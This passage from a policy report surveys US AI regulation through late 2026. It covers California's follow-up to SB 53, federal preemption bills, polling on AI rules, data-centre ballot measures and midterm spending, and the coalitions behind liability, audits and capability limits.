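OpenAI still supported the law after the immunity offer shrank, so its support evidently did not depend on immunity. But a voluntary audit requires very little of a developer, and companies might demand more in return for a compulsory one.

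California may go further. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to report by 16 November on several stricter measures, including placing auditors inside frontier laboratories and requiring a government-verified "kill switch". He also asked about extending incident reports to losses of control, which would address the gap in SB 53 that left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

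### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the White House considered too burdensome.

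The most detailed proposal was the Great American AI Act, put forward in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the CLAIM Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, while leaving them free to regulate its use. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced an outside audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 100-day violation could have cost up to $100 million, far more than under SB 53.

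The exchange satisfied few people who wanted regulation. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the president of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, said that limiting what states can do "is not acceptable". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the override "a generational mistake". More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it.

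Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could no longer impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports.

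Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that states could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and apply general law. A negligence claim or Colorado's rule on hiring tools should therefore survive, while SB 53's duties would not. This is probably the best evidence that rules about use and harm last longer politically, because even legislators who insist on one national rulebook for developers are willing to let states differ on use.

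The Trump administration has been less willing to accept such rules. The Justice Department joined opponents of Colorado's original law, which regulated how AI is used. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override such a law wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that the FTC has no power to override state law.

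Trahan changed course after the midterm elections with an outline, dated 19 November, that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. No override had become law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, doubted that Congress would complete a comprehensive AI law within a year. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

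For now, the White House has relied on promises from the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord partly overlaps with the state laws, but no court can enforce it, so the companies had little reason to oppose it.

Congress has done more about specific abuses. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills up to 3 August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The Senate has also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who knowingly make or distribute sexual deepfakes. A liability bill can evidently pass a chamber of Congress when it holds the wrongdoer liable. The AI LEAD Act,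 which would make developers liable for defective systems, has not passed either chamber.

### What people tell pollsters

Americans say they want AI regulation, but polls show less clearly which kind they want. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* both found large majorities in favor of regulation. In a later survey, Verasight (2026) asked about stronger powers. The table paraphrases the questions.

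| Poll | Sample, all in 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 2,840 voters, published in April | How much should government regulate AI? | 57% significantly; 91% at least somewhat |
| Verasight | Same survey | Who should be responsible for AI safety? | 43% developers, 28% government, 26% an independent third party |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |
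| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June | Should the federal government be able to block the release of any AI system deemed risky? | 81% support |
| Verasight | Same survey | Should companies have to publish all their internal safety tests? | 89% support |

The 81% is striking because a government that can block a release has much the same power as a licensing authority. Voters don't seem to share legislators' reluctance to restrict developers. In the April survey, they also wanted AI regulated about as heavily as medicines (61% for significant regulation) and more heavily than airlines (47%), which suggests they see AI more as a drug than as an ordinary tool.

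But people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. In the June survey, 69% also supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, which is more radical than most proposals in Congress. The results show that people are angry or worried, but they don't show how people would vote if a limit made AI products worse or more expensive.

Support for a complete halt seems much weaker. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners for licensing or a temporary pause can use that finding more easily than those who want a permanent ban.

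The April question about responsibility comes closest to covering liability, but it is ambiguous. Someone who says developers should be responsible for safety may want them to pay for accidents or may just trust them to prevent accidents, so it would be wrong to count the 43% as support for strict liability.

### Data centres and the midterms

On 3 November 2026, voters accepted one kind of limit on building AI, restrictions on data centres, by wide margins. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, they approved 40 of 41 such ballot measures, including a construction ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

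Most of these voters were probably not thinking about dangerous models. In the article's August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A local ban also does little to limit AI capabilities if the developer can build in another state.

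Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to connect the two issues. Their bill would stop construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed several laws, including one requiring the government to review AI products before release. Neither chamber had passed the bill by August.

AI mattered in the election, though other issues mattered more. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres influenced more than half of voters but were not the most crucial issue.

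The industry and its critics also spent heavily on candidates. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Its higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It is also unclear whether all the winners will support its agenda. Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI regulation after the group spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

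Three authors of well-known state AI laws ran for the US House. Wiener won in California, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's original law, won in Colorado. Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June. A group funded by Leading the Future had spent over $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million to support him. Wiener's laws were about developers and Rutinel's was about use, so the results don't show that voters punish authors of one kind of law more than the other.

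Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, but they will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. An industry can block a bill by winning at any one of these stages.

### Who supports which demand

Rules that protect children attract the widest coalition. Parents have brought several of the best-known chatbot lawsuits, and the White House included child safety in its framework. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports overriding state laws on AI development, wants states and parents to keep the power to protect children. In June, the House passed a package that includes her rules on chatbots for minors.

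Some of the same families support liability for developers, as do consumer groups, safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, and politicians as different as Senators Durbin and Hawley. Trial lawyers earn money from successful claims, so they have a financial interest in liability and are likely to resist any offer of immunity. Businesses that only use AI might want developers to pay for faulty models, but they would oppose a law like New Jersey's A5607, which could make an ordinary shop strictly liable for its chatbot.

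Support for capability limits comes more from safety groups and worried AI researchers. Unions overlap with this coalition because the AFL-CIO defends states' power to regulate AI development as well as use. Some of the coalition's money comes from the AI industry. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Investors are divided too. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fund Leading the Future, but Ron Conway, another venture capitalist who had donated to it, distanced himself from the group in October.

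The coalitions don't have to compete. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap in which the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asks for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

| Demand | What its supporters had won by early December 2026 | What they had lost or not yet won |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules on use | TAKE IT DOWN Act; state laws in Texas and Colorado | Colorado's duty to take care against discrimination |
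| Liability for developers | The EU's product liability rules | SB 1047; the EU's AI Liability Directive; any broad American statute |
| Reports and audits by developers | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Large fines; Utah's bill |
| Limits on training or release | No American licensing law or compute cap | The RAISE Act's ban on risky releases |

When the industry has opposed both, developer liability has done only slightly better in legislatures than capability limits, mainly because of Europe. Liability has a large advantage outside legislatures, because families and state attorneys general can already sue under existing law, as California's attorney general has done over the Hugging Face attack. A general licensing system or a compute cap requires a legislature. In November, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and any of the five could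 bring a similar case without a new statute.
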